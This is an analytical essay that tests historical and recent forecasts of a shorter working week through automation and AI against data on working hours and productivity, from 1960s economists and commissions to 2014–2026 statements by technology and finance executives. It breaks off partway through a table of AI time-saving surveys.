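The automation Reuther described to Congress in 1955 was mostly factory-line machinery. Ten years later people were worrying about computers, which could also do office work. The United States had about 100 of them in the early 1950s and 22,500 by 1965, according to Time's *This 50-Year-Old Prediction About Computers Will Make You Sad* (2015), which looks back at a cover story from April 1965. Forecasts of a much shorter working week became common, but few came from business leaders. The forecasters who came closest to the actual figures expected hours to fall slowly.

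### Herbert Simon on machines that could do any job

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do" within twenty years. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* dates the sentence to 1965 and attributes it to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while the web page *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to *The New Science of Management Decision*, published in 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and computers were far from having this ability in either year.

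Simon was describing what machines could do, and he did not expect people to stop working. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains Simon's view through comparative advantage, in which people and computers each do the work at which they are relatively better. If a computer keeps accounts a thousand times as fast as a person but deals with customers only twice as fast, and computers are scarce, a firm gains most by using them for the accounts and leaving the customers to people. The argument weakens as computers become cheap enough to do both jobs.

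Simon also argued with the economist Robert Heilbroner about whether people would run out of things to buy. Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes Heilbroner's review of Simon's book. Simon expected the average family to earn $28,000 a year soon after 2000, in 1966 dollars. Heilbroner extended the same growth to $224,000 by about 2066 and doubted that demand could keep up. In a letter to the New York Review of Books, Simon (1966) asked whether Heilbroner would have trouble spending $14,000 a year, the average he expected for 1986, and said the next generation's economic problems would be ones of scarcity.

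Heilbroner was repeating Keynes's belief that wants would level off, and Simon was closer to the truth about demand. But Simon had incomes doubling in twenty years, which requires growth of about 3.5 percent a year. American output per hour has grown by only 2.1 percent a year since 1947.

### Where the 22-hour week came from

Juanita Kreps, an economist at Duke University, testified on 7 June 1967 to a Senate subcommittee on retirement led by Walter Mondale. Her evidence is the only source of the often-repeated story that experts told the Senate in the 1960s to expect a 22-hour week by 1985, though she thought such a week unlikely. The Senate record contains both her testimony and her written statement.

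Kreps adjusted projections by the National Planning Association, a research group, to show what the economy could produce if people kept working about 40 hours a week for 49 weeks a year. Output per person would rise by a little over 80 percent between 1965 and 1985. She then considered how much less Americans could work if they took all of that growth as free time and kept their 1965 living standards. Dividing 40 hours by about 1.82 gives a 22-hour week, or dividing 49 weeks by the same number gives a 27-week year. She calculated that people could instead retire at 38.

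These forecasts described how much leisure economic growth could allow. Kreps told the senators that Americans were unlikely to take all of that growth as leisure. She offered a more realistic case in which they took a third of it as leisure, roughly the share she thought they had taken since 1900. In that case, after allowing for an extra week's holiday and some retraining, the working week would be about 37.5 hours in 1980. She also said that attempts to shorten the workweek had had little success.

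She and the economist Joseph Spengler had first made the projections for a national commission on automation that reported in 1966. In April 1989, a Time article on Americans' lack of time described the Senate testimony as indicating that people "could be working just 22 hours a week" by 1985. The article kept the word "could" but left out the condition about living standards and the more realistic case.

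### Forecasts of actual hours

Joseph Froomkin, an economist at the computer maker IBM, told Time in 1965 that automation would eventually bring a 20-hour week, perhaps within a century. Halving a 40-hour week in a hundred years requires hours to fall by 0.7 percent a year, somewhat faster than the long-run rate of decline of just under 0.5 percent that Boppart and Krusell found. Froomkin was more cautious than the "radical prophets" in the same story, who imagined that as little as 2 percent of the workforce would have jobs.

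The Research Institute of America, which advised companies, sent its clients a report called "Your Business in the Next 15 Years". According to the Life editorial *Machine Wants Our Jobs, Let's Buy It* (1964), the institute expected shorter hours, longer schooling and earlier retirement by 1980, whether people wanted them or not. It expected managers to be the exception, because there would be too few people aged 40 to 55 and three executives would have to do the work of four. The editorial gives no figure for hours, so it does not support the claim that the institute forecast a 15 percent cut by 1975. A cut that fast would have used up slightly more than half of productivity growth at the rate of the time.

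The gloomiest warning came in March 1964, when the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of writers and academics, wrote to President Johnson that computers and self-regulating machines had created almost unlimited productive capacity that needed less and less labour. The committee asked the government to guarantee everyone an income. It predicted unemployment rather than a shorter week for people with jobs.

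In 1967 the news presenter Walter Cronkite told viewers that a government report projected a 30-hour week and month-long vacations by 2000, according to Gizmodo's *The Late Great American Promise of Less Work*. That November a North Carolina newspaper reported that the political scientist Sebastian de Grazia forecast a work week of 31 hours by 2000, "perhaps as few as 21", and of 26 or even 16 hours by 2020. Gizmodo's *16-Hour Work Week by Year 2020 (1967)* reproduces the newspaper article.

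The newspaper did not explain de Grazia's figures. American output per hour was then growing by 2.8 percent a year. At that rate, moving to the longer weeks would take a little under 30 percent of the gains, and moving to the shorter ones 60 to 70 percent. The figures also seem inconsistent with his own writing. *A dream of ease* (Granter, 2008), a history of such predictions, quotes de Grazia's warning in a book of the early 1960s that prophecies of more free time had so far "all been wrong". He may have given a range of projections that the newspaper reported as a forecast.

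The futurist Herman Kahn, who had a reputation for extravagance, made a modest forecast in *The Year 2000* (1967). Granter reports that Kahn expected annual hours to fall from 2,000 to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000. That decline would require people to take 6 to 18 percent of productivity growth as time off. Elsewhere in the book, Kahn asked readers to assume a "drastically reduced" work week, so the book can be cited for either a modest or a drastic reduction.

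| Forecast | Background | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froomkin, 1965 | IBM economist | 20 hours a week, perhaps within a century | Not due until about 2065 |
| Kreps's realistic case, 1967 | Academic economist | 37.5 hours a week for 48 weeks in 1980, or 1,800 hours a year | 1,853 hours a year |
| Kahn, 1967 | Futurist | 1,700 to 1,900 hours a year by 2000 | 1,878 hours a year |
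| De Grazia, 1967 | Political scientist | 31 hours a week by 2000, perhaps 21 | 43.3 hours for full-time men, 37.2 for full-time women |
| Report cited by Cronkite, 1967 | Government | 30 hours a week and a month's vacation by 2000 | The same full-time weeks, with 20 days' holiday |

The last column uses Huberman and Minns's figures. Their annual series was probably below 2,000 hours when Kahn wrote, so hours fell by less than the comparison with his forecast suggests. The weekly forecasts are closer to the lower payroll average, but even that average has stayed above 32 hours.

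### The 1966 commission on automation

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964 because unemployment had stayed high for a decade and many people blamed machines. The U.S. Senate's hearing record, *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), reproduces an early proposal that would have given business and labour five seats each.

The commission's fourteen members included the business leaders Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, Edwin Land of Polaroid, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments and the electricity executive Philip Sporn. Walter Reuther, Joseph Beirne of the communications workers and Albert Hayes of the machinists came from the unions. The economist Robert Solow and the sociologist Daniel Bell were also members. Watson took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because IBM sold them.

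In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress rejected the idea that productivity was about to rise so much that jobs would become obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. The commission considered this a substantial increase but not a sharp break with the past.

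The commission also considered a study of 20 major innovations, which found that the time from technical discovery to commercial introduction had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after 1945. It concluded that most discoveries with a large economic effect in the next ten years must already be in commercial development. Twenty innovations are a small sample, but the reasoning is a useful check on Simon's claim, since nobody in 1966 was developing a machine that could do any job.

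The commission explained unemployment with simple arithmetic. If workers produce more per hour and more people want jobs, the economy has to sell more output to keep everyone employed, unless each person works less:

Output growth needed = productivity growth + labour force growth − yearly fall in hours per worker

The commission expected productivity, counting government workers, to grow by about 2.8 percent a year over the next few years, and the labour force by 1.9 percent. With hours falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year, output had to grow by about 4.3 percent a year to stop unemployment rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 percent a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. Computers were spreading throughout, so the fall is good evidence that weak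 demand had caused most of the unemployment.

The commission expected "a continued slow and irregular decline" in working hours. Hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year, which amounts to a leisure share of roughly an eighth, close to the 11 percent that Huberman and Minns's figures imply for 1950 to 1980. This was the most accurate expectation of the decade, and the members reached it by extending the recent record rather than asking what computers might do.

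The panel of executives and union leaders agreed on how fast working hours were likely to fall, but not on whether anyone should speed that up. President Johnson had asked them to consider the proper length of the working day, week, year and lifetime. After many hours of debate, they reported that their views were too far apart for any meaningful recommendation, and they decided not to publish their differences. Reuther, Beirne and Hayes added a comment that the report lacked urgency, and Sporn and Haggerty added one that it gave technology too little credit.

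Granter reports that in 1956 Bell thought automation might eliminate workers from production completely. By 1973, however, Bell was dismissing the Triple Revolution letter as an example of the habit of "overdramatizing a momentary innovation".

### Gilbert Burck's dissent

In 1954 Fortune calculated that a four-day week would arrive within about 25 years. In March 1970, when some forecasters were predicting a three-day week of 24 hours, it published Gilbert Burck's article "There'll Be Less Leisure Than You Think". Burck wrote that experts claimed work would "practically wither away", and he answered "No such luck", as Fortune recounted in a 2014 article on the leisure revolution.

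Burck concluded that people would probably have to work as hard as ever for a long time. He gave two reasons. First, more and more people would work in government and in services such as health care and education, where productivity was harder to raise than in factories. Second, not everybody could yet buy everything he needed, "to say nothing of everything he wants", so the United States would remain a "scarcity" economy.

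A simple example shows how services can slow a whole economy's growth. In an economy of 100 workers, 50 make goods and 50 provide services, each producing one unit a day, and people always want equal amounts of both. If factory productivity doubles while service productivity stays the same, 33 people will make goods and 67 will provide services. The economy will then produce about 67 units of each, a gain of a third. If factory productivity doubles again, 20 people will make goods and 80 will provide services, and output will rise by only a fifth. Each improvement in the factories raises output less because fewer people work there. Kreps warned in 1967 that a rapid move from manufacturing to services could slow growth in this way.

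Spending has changed as Burck expected. Fortune reports that health care rose from 4.6 percent of American GDP in 1960 to 9.5 percent in 1985 and 16.4 percent in 2011, and that college costs rose fivefold after 1985. These figures fit his argument but don't prove it, because richer and older people also want more medical care. He was also right about working hours, which fell by only about 0.15 percent a year between 1972 and 2011.

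Burck's other reason, that people still wanted more goods, better explains why factories kept the 40-hour week. According to The American Prospect's *Overworked Underemployed* (2001), the average week of manufacturing production workers stayed between 40.1 and 40.4 hours through the first four business cycles after the Second World War. It then rose to 41 hours between 1989 and 1996, with record overtime. Slow productivity growth in services cannot explain this, because manufacturing productivity had been growing by 2.6 percent a year when the commission reported, which gave factories plenty of gains to turn into free time.

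People may later have come to want more time off. The Economic Policy Institute (1992) cited a survey in which 48 percent of people earning only $20,000 a year said they would give up a day's pay each week for an extra day off. Ten years earlier, very few Americans had preferred free time to income. However, respondents did not have to act on their answers, and payroll figures show no such shift.

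### The productivity slowdown

The forecasters of the 1960s assumed that productivity would keep growing as it had since the war. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by roughly 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995. Growth then rose to around 2.5 percent a year for the rest of the 1990s.

Burck had foreseen slower growth, but the move into services probably explains only part of the slowdown. Jobs had been shifting towards offices and services since the 1940s, while productivity was growing fast, and they kept shifting in the late 1990s, when growth recovered. Farming had also given the post-war figures a boost that could not last, because a country can move most of its farm workers into other jobs only once. Without agriculture, the commission's figure of 3.2 percent a year falls to 2.5 percent.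 Output per hour on farms was rising by 5.7 percent a year, and the number of people working on them fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964.

The leisure-share formula gives a rough estimate of how much the slowdown affected working hours. The table starts with a 40-hour week in 1973 and shows how long the week would have been in 2000.

| Share of gains taken as shorter hours | Productivity grows 2.8% a year throughout | Productivity grows as it actually did |
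|---|---|---|
| 11 percent, as in 1950 to 1980 | 36.8 hours | 38.0 hours |
| One third, as Kreps supposed | 31.1 hours | 34.4 hours |

If growth had stayed fast and a third of it had gone to leisure, the week would have been about 31 hours, the longer of de Grazia's two figures for 2000. With the slowdown and a smaller share going to leisure, it would have been 38 hours. The slowdown accounts for one to three of the seven hours' difference, depending on the leisure share used, and the smaller share accounts for the rest.

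Even with the slow years, productivity growth since 1975 would have let Americans cut their hours by more than a third without producing less per worker than in 1975. *Productivity and the Workweek* (2000) estimates that productivity had risen almost 70 percent since 1975, enough to match the output of a 40-hour week in 1975 in 23 hours. That estimate looks too high, because the growth rates given above imply a rise of about 53 percent, which would mean a week of about 26 hours.

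The slowdown may also have reduced the share of gains that people wanted to take as free time. The economist David Rosnick told Fortune in 2014 that most people's incomes were not growing, and that many households had got ahead only by having a second person work. Such families have good reason to resist a cut in hours, since their incomes have risen only through longer hours.

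## Executives' forecasts of a shorter week through AI, 2014 to 2026

Few business leaders forecast shorter working hours in the 1960s. Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, had done so in 1958 as an executive of the computer maker Sperry Rand. He predicted that automation would make three-day weeks the norm, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The failed promise of a 3-day workweek*. Executives now often make such forecasts, citing AI. Like Groves, nearly all of them run, finance or own shares in companies that gain when the technology spreads.

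### Larry Page and Jack Ma

Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, discussed a shorter week in a 2014 interview with the investor Vinod Khosla, alongside his co-founder Sergey Brin. Newcomb (2014) reported the conversation that July in *Google Co-Founder Says People Shouldn't Have to Work So Much*. In the transcript, *Fireside Chat with Google Co-Founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page*, Page guesses that people could meet their basic needs, such as housing, security and opportunities for their children, with less than 1 percent of the work they do, or less than 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. The guess was too low, since Khosla had just pointed out that farming alone takes about 2 percent of American workers.

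Larry Page suggested that if jobs became scarce there should be "a coordinated way to just reduce the workweek", but he did not forecast that hours would fall. He thought many people would be unhappy with nothing to do. He had been talking to Richard Branson, who was urging British employers to hire two part-time workers in place of one full-time worker. Page admitted that this would cost employers slightly more, as Kellogg's had found with its six-hour shifts.

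Page said that everyone he asked wanted an extra week's holiday or a four-day week, but he did not mention pay. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, reports asking workers in 2018 how many days a week they would choose to work if their pay stayed the same. Four days was the most popular answer, at 34 percent, but 28 percent still chose five.

Brin immediately disagreed with Page, saying that in the near term the need for labour would shift from one place to another because people always want more goods, entertainment or creativity. Page replied that nobody really knew. Google had recently bought the AI company DeepMind, so it had a stake in the question. It has not announced a shorter week for its own staff.

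Jack Ma co-founded Alibaba, a Chinese internet company that sells cloud computing and AI services. In June 2017 he told CNBC that within thirty years people might work four hours a day, four days a week. As evidence, he said his grandfather had worked sixteen hours a day in the fields. At a conference in Shanghai in August 2019 he described an even shorter week of three four-hour days. But that April he had defended the "996" schedule common in Chinese technology companies, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, and told Alibaba's staff that being able to work such hours was a blessing. That schedule is 72 hours a week, six times as long as the week he described in Shanghai.

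### Jamie Dimon's three and a half days

Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, has repeatedly forecast a shorter working week through AI over three years, though the details have changed. He first did so in October 2023, when he told Bloomberg TV that AI could take a day and a half off the working week and that viewers' children would "probably" work three and a half days (Fortune, 2023).

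At a business conference in Miami in November 2025, Jamie Dimon guessed that the working week across developed countries would shrink to three and a half days in "20, 30, 40 years" (Fortune, 2025). In the spring of 2026 he settled on thirty years, telling CBS News that "your kids" would probably be working three and a half days a week by then (*Jamie Dimon says "life will be better" with AI*). In his letter to shareholders that April, he wrote that AI "will eventually reduce the workweek in the developed world", but gave no number or date (Burleigh, 2026, *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon predicts AI will cut the workweek*).

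In a radio interview the same month (The Public's Radio, *Jamie Dimon*), Dimon said there was "a good chance" of a three-day week because developed countries had gone from six and a half days a week to five, and from twelve hours a day to eight. Walter Polakov had extrapolated the same trend to a two-hour day in 1923. Dimon's history is right, but most of the change he described happened before 1940.

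His forecast would require hours to fall unusually fast. Going from five days to three and a half cuts weekly hours by 30 percent if the length of the day stays the same. The table uses the leisure-share formula and assumes that output per hour keeps growing by 2.1 percent a year, the American average since 1947.

| Time taken | Yearly fall in hours | Leisure share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.8% | 85% |
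| 30 years | 1.2% | 57% |
| 40 years | 0.9% | 42% |

American annual hours fell by 1.4 percent a year between 1913 and 1929, so the thirty-year version of Dimon's forecast is possible, but that fall lasted only sixteen years. If workers took 11 percent of productivity gains as shorter hours, as they did from 1950 to 1980, output per hour would have to grow by about 11 percent a year for three decades. Dimon did not say whether he expected much faster productivity growth or expected workers to take a much larger share of the gains as shorter hours.

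JPMorgan gains from AI as a user and as an investor. It had about 2,000 people building AI systems in 2025, and Dimon's 2026 letter describes a ten-year, $1.5 trillion plan to finance and invest in strategic industries, including AI. The bank has not shortened its own week. It has required staff to be in the office five days a week since early 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Dimon told CBS that he would "crush" companies that let people work remotely. The attendance rule does not set the number of hours, but the bank's current schedule is far from the one he forecasts.

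### Gates, Huang, Yuan and Musk

In September 2026, Burleigh's article *Zoom’s CEO agrees with Bill Gates, Jensen Huang, and Jamie Dimon* grouped the four men under a headline that described a three-day week as "coming soon", although none of them had said quite that.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates expected AI to remove the need for people in "most things" within ten years, so he asked on *The Tonight Show* in 2025, "Should we just work like 2 or 3 days a week?" By August 2026 he was warning of one of the most turbulent periods in human history. Microsoft, which sells AI software and computing power, is the only company in this group known to have tried a shorter week. Schawbel reports that its Japanese subsidiary measured a 40 percent rise in productivity during a trial of a four-day week. The company also limited meetings to thirty minutes and five people, so the extra day off may account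 for only part of the gain.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. He said in August 2025 that AI would "probably" bring a four-day week, but also that people would be "busier in the future than now". Both could be true if people fit the same work into four longer days, as Fortune suggested in 1954. Nvidia earns money from AI whether working hours rise or fall, and Huang has not announced a four-day week at the company.

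Eric Yuan of the video-meeting company Zoom told the New York Times in 2025 that "every company will support three days, four days a week". He did not say when, and a company could "support" a four-day week by letting a few employees ask for one. Zoom sells AI assistants for meetings and has not announced a shorter week of its own.

A general four-day week would be a smaller change than the one Dimon forecast, but still a large one. At 2.1 percent annual productivity growth, workers would reach it in about eleven years if they took the whole gain as time off, and in nearly a century if they took 11 percent of it.

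At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, Elon Musk predicted that work would become optional in ten to twenty years. He compared future work to growing vegetables at home, which people do because they like it. His companies develop AI models and humanoid robots, so few people would gain more if he were right. Yet after buying Twitter in 2022, he told its employees to commit to long hours at high intensity or leave.

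Other investors have made similar claims. Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said in 2023 that AI could lead to three-day weeks, and the financier Anthony Scaramucci expects three or four days "in our lifetimes", by Schawbel's account. Fortune (2024) reports that the hedge fund manager Steve Cohen was investing in golf because he expected people to have Fridays free. His investment pays off only if people get more free time, whereas AI shares can be profitable even if they don't.

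### Jeff Bezos and the labour shortage

In an interview that Fox News broadcast on 7 October 2026, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos forecast that some people would choose to work less because they could afford to support a family "working three days a week" (Fore, 2026, *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households*). He also said that families would no longer need two earners, though they could still have them, and that employers would struggle to hire.

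Bezos had developed the argument over several months. In a May interview, which CNBC (2026) transcribed, he compared AI to a bulldozer that replaces a shovel. He said productivity would make food and housing cheaper, provided governments did not regulate AI too early. He also said one person in many two-earner households would leave work, and he expected a labour shortage as a result. The Washington Examiner's *Bezos says AI will create labor shortages, not unemployment* (2026) reports that he repeated this at a conference in Paris in June.

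In an interview on 11 June he instead attributed the shortage to demand for workers, which he said would grow faster than the supply, according to the Miami Herald's *Jeff Bezos makes strong argument about impact of AI on jobs*. The two explanations have different consequences for hours. If people leave work because they feel rich enough, the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. If employers compete for scarce workers, they will offer higher pay or more overtime, which strengthens the substitution effect and could keep people at work for longer.

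The arithmetic behind the three-day week is plausible. To earn five days' pay in three, a worker would need hourly pay to rise by two thirds after inflation. If pay keeps up with productivity growth of 2.1 percent a year, that takes about 25 years. But the worker would have today's standard of living while neighbours who still worked five days had a much higher one. Juanita Kreps described this choice to the Senate in 1967, and she doubted that many people would give up all the extra income.

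The history of two-earner families also counts against Bezos's prediction. Murray-Sterzel (2026), in *Jeff Bezos predicts AI could let families live on one paycheck*, cites a Pew Research Center finding that both parents worked full-time in 52 percent of American different-sex couples with children in 2025, compared with 31 percent in 1975. Output per hour more than doubled over the same period. Women also had reasons besides family income to take jobs, so these figures do not show that productivity caused the change, but second earners did not leave work overall as productivity rose.

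Even if Bezos is right, the average working week might not get shorter. If one parent gives up a job, the household works fewer hours, but the other parent may still work forty. If the parent who left had worked part-time, average hours per worker would rise. The payroll average, which is calculated per job, would also rise if people gave up short second jobs, as Bezos expects them to.

Mullick (2026), in *Jeff Bezos says AI could enable three-day workweeks*, notes that Bezos gave no timeline and did not explain how higher productivity would lead to higher pay or shorter hours for workers. That is a serious omission because workers' share of American business output is the lowest on record. Murray-Sterzel makes the same objection, noting that companies could keep the gains as profit or cut jobs.

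Bezos has stakes in AI through three companies. Amazon plans to spend over $200 billion this year, mostly on data centres. He is co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, which started with $6.2 billion to build AI tools for engineers, and his space company, Blue Origin, wants to put data centres in orbit. Amazon has cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since late 2025, which Bezos attributes to overhiring during the pandemic rather than AI. He announced no change to working hours at Amazon. When an interviewer asked Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, about a four-day week in 2024, Jassy declined to endorse one and praised the effects of bringing people back to the office.

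### The dissent of Sam Altman and Mark Dixon

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, does not expect AI to bring the leisure that technologists have promised. He said on the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026 that people never get "the four-hour workweek at mass scale," according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek*. He argued that people keep thinking of new things to want and to make for one another, and that they judge their lives by comparison with other people's. He also thinks they like to create things and feel useful.

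Brin had made the first of these arguments to Page in 2014. The second is Keynes's point about relative needs, which he conceded might be insatiable. As TechSpot points out, the third is less convincing for people in dull jobs, many of whom would gladly work fewer hours for the same pay.

Altman's forecast is milder than the coverage suggested. He ruled out a four-hour week, not a four-day week as TechRadar's *Feeling stressed and overworked?* and Hola (2026) reported, so a 32-hour week would not prove him wrong. He said people would be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be", which compares the future with old expectations, not with how busy people are now. Hola also quoted his remark, which the other reports left out, that leisure "has gone in that direction", meaning that it has grown as promised. In the critical article *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead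 to*, Tangermann (2026) read him as telling workers to keep grinding.

Three months earlier, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* had suggested that employers turn productivity gains from AI into better benefits, higher pay or shorter hours. NDTV's *OpenAI proposes a four-day work week to share AI productivity gains* reports that the full paper asked governments to encourage trials of a 32-hour, four-day week with no loss of pay. Output would have to stay the same, so workers would need to produce 25 percent more per hour and would take the whole gain as time off. If a trial succeeded, the employer would make the shorter week permanent or give workers paid time off that they could save up.

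*Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) is consistent with Altman's prediction that people will stay busy, because someone can propose a policy and doubt that it will happen. OpenAI calls its ideas "exploratory" on the paper's web page, and The Next Web (2026) reports that Altman described the paper as a starting point, not a prescription. OpenAI has not announced a four-day week for its own staff. Altman's prediction also suits OpenAI, whose critics accuse it of destroying jobs.

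Mark Dixon, chief executive of the office-rental company IWG, responded to Gates and Musk by saying that a shorter week would come "no time soon". According to Schawbel's summary, Dixon argues that companies and workers both face high costs, so employers cannot pay the same wages for fewer hours or pass the expense on to customers. He also expects companies to fill any time that AI frees with new tasks, because AI will speed up their development and create more work.

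Elbert Gary made the same argument about wages against the five-day week in 1926, and it is weak in both cases because output per hour can rise. Dixon's argument about new tasks is stronger. If workers produce 25 percent more per hour, an employer who keeps the five-day week gets 25 percent more output for the same wages. An employer who can sell the extra output has little reason to give up the fifth day.

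Dixon has a commercial interest, since IWG's business depends on people going to work. It has more than eight million users in 122 countries, and a general four-day week would probably reduce demand for its desks. Schawbel offers better evidence for the same conclusion. He has studied four-day weeks for seven years and thinks they work, but he also thinks Dimon and Gates are almost certainly wrong, because companies have usually used new technology to produce more. In one six-month trial, 33 businesses gave more than 900 workers full pay for 80 percent of their usual hours. None of the companies planned to return to their old hours, and those that supplied figures reported 8 percent higher revenue. These results may not apply to employers in general, because companies that expect a shorter week to work are probably more likely to join a trial.

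### Which of the forecasts anyone can score

Readers can check a forecast of the working week only if it specifies how short the week will be, by when, and for whom. The table assesses each statement on these three points.

| Speaker | Claim | Date | Whose week | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page, 2014 | Proposes a shorter week if jobs run short | None | People in general | A forecast, a number and a date |
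| Ma, 2017 | People may work four days of four hours | 2047 | "People" | Which countries |
| Ma, 2019 | Three days of four hours | None firm | "People" | Date and countries |
| Dimon, October 2023 | Probably three and a half days | None | Viewers' children | Date |
| Dimon, November 2025 | Three and a half days, as a guess | 2045 to 2065 | The developed world | Length of the day |
| Dimon, spring 2026 | Probably three and a half days | 2056 | "Your kids" | Which countries |
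| Dimon's letter, April 2026 | The week will eventually shrink | None | The developed world | Number and date |
| Gates, 2025 | Asks whether people should work two or three days | None | "We" | A forecast and a date |
| Huang, 2025 | Probably four days | None | Not stated | Date and population |
| Yuan, 2025 | Companies will support three or four days | None | Every company | Date |
| Musk, 2025 | Work will be optional | 2035 to 2045 | Everyone | Number |
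| Bezos, October 2026 | Some people will choose three days | None | Some families | Date and how many families |
| Altman, July 2026 | No four-hour week for most people | None | Society at large | Date |
| Dixon, 2026 | No shorter week soon | "No time soon" | Companies | Number and date |

Only Dimon's forecast of November 2025 gives a number, a date and a population. His dates range from 2045 to 2065, so nobody can call the forecast wrong before 2065. It also gives the length of the week in days, not hours. Three and a half days come to 28 hours if each is eight hours long, but to 35 if each is ten, slightly more than the current American payroll average of 34.4. A fair test would compare average weekly hours per worker across the developed countries with 28.

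Bezos's forecast is hard to prove wrong because it is already partly true. Many American hospital nurses work full time in three twelve-hour shifts a week, and some support families on that pay. His claim would be testable if he said what share of workers would choose three days and by what year. Dimon's letter has a similar weakness, since a half-hour fall in the average week, at any time, would make it correct.

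A four-hour week in any large country would refute Altman's forecast, but he gave no date after which it could be confirmed. Musk gave a date, but whether work is "optional" depends on how much income people would have without it, and he did not specify an amount.

Executives are sometimes more precise. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. The word "could" makes the forecast less definite, but its figures can be compared with employment records in 2030.

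## What has happened to working hours since generative AI came into use

The executives' forecasts of a shorter working week are all for 2035 or later. Generative AI came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The average American workweek has not changed in the four years since, although workers who use AI report that it saves them an hour or more a week.

### Official hours and productivity

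In its first estimate for November 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2022) put the average workweek at private American employers at 34.4 hours. In November 2026, it again reported 34.4 hours. The factory workweek lengthened slightly, from 40.2 hours to 40.5.

Output per hour grew quickly over the same period, rising by 2.7 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, and by 2.1 percent in the year after that. The total gain was about 10 percent. If Americans had taken 11 percent of that gain as shorter hours, the same share as from 1950 to 1980, the average week would have fallen by about 22 minutes. At the pace that Jamie Dimon's three-and-a-half-day week requires, it would have fallen by more than an hour and a half. The Bureau publishes the average to the nearest six minutes,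 so even the smaller fall should probably have shown up.

AI cannot have started this growth, because productivity began rising faster within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before employers could have reorganised work around it. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, suggests that AI may have contributed more recently, along with greater efficiency and better use of existing staff.

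Changes in total hours account for little of the growth in output in the table. The American rows cover the business sector and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The British row comes from *Q3 2026*, McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles's (2026) analysis for the Productivity Institute.

| | Output per hour | Output | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | +3.0% | +3.0% | 0.0% |
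| United States, 2025 | +2.2% | +2.5% | +0.3% |
| United States, year to second quarter of 2026 | +2.1% | +2.5% | +0.4% |
| United Kingdom, year to third quarter of 2026 | +2.5% | +2.0% | −0.5% |

In Britain, output per hour rose by 2.5 percent over the year and output per worker by 2.0 percent, so hours per worker fell by about 0.5 percent, or some ten minutes in an average week. Workers took about a fifth of the productivity gain as leisure, not far from the 16 percent that British men took between 1931 and 2011. A single year is weak evidence, and the result depends on how statisticians count hours. The Office for National Statistics adopted a new method that quarter. Under its previous method, which relies on a household survey, hours worked are higher and productivity growth is slower.

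American workers have been able to afford less additional free time than the productivity figures suggest. Hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for inflation, rose by only 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as fast as output per hour, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

### How much time workers say AI saves

The best American evidence on time savings comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In November 2024, workers who used generative AI reported that it had saved them 5.4 percent of their hours in the previous week. The St. Louis Fed, which published the research, puts this at 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who did not use AI, the reported saving was 1.4 percent of working hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming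 (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, estimate that these time savings raise productivity across the whole workforce by about 1.1 percent.

The total time saved has since risen to 1.6 percent of all working hours in early 2025 and 2.2 percent in early 2026, according to the economists' quarterly tracker, which the bank publishes as FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026). If productivity gains have grown in proportion, AI would account for about 1.7 percentage points of the 10 percent rise in output per hour since the start of 2023. If workers had instead taken the saved time off, the average American working week would be about 45 minutes shorter.

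Other surveys have produced very different estimates. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found average time savings of 3 percent in Denmark. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), users in professional jobs reported working 2.8 percent less and those in administrative jobs 1.9 percent less. The London School of Economics and the consulting firm Protiviti reported much larger savings, averaging 7.5 hours a week, from a 2025 survey of nearly 3,000 workers and 240 executives, according to Hamilton's *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time*. In Codreanu and colleagues' *AI in Science* (2026), 637 American and British scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week.

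| Survey | Who answered | Hours saved in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* | AI users in administrative jobs | 0.8 |
| *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* | AI users in professional jobs | 1.1 |
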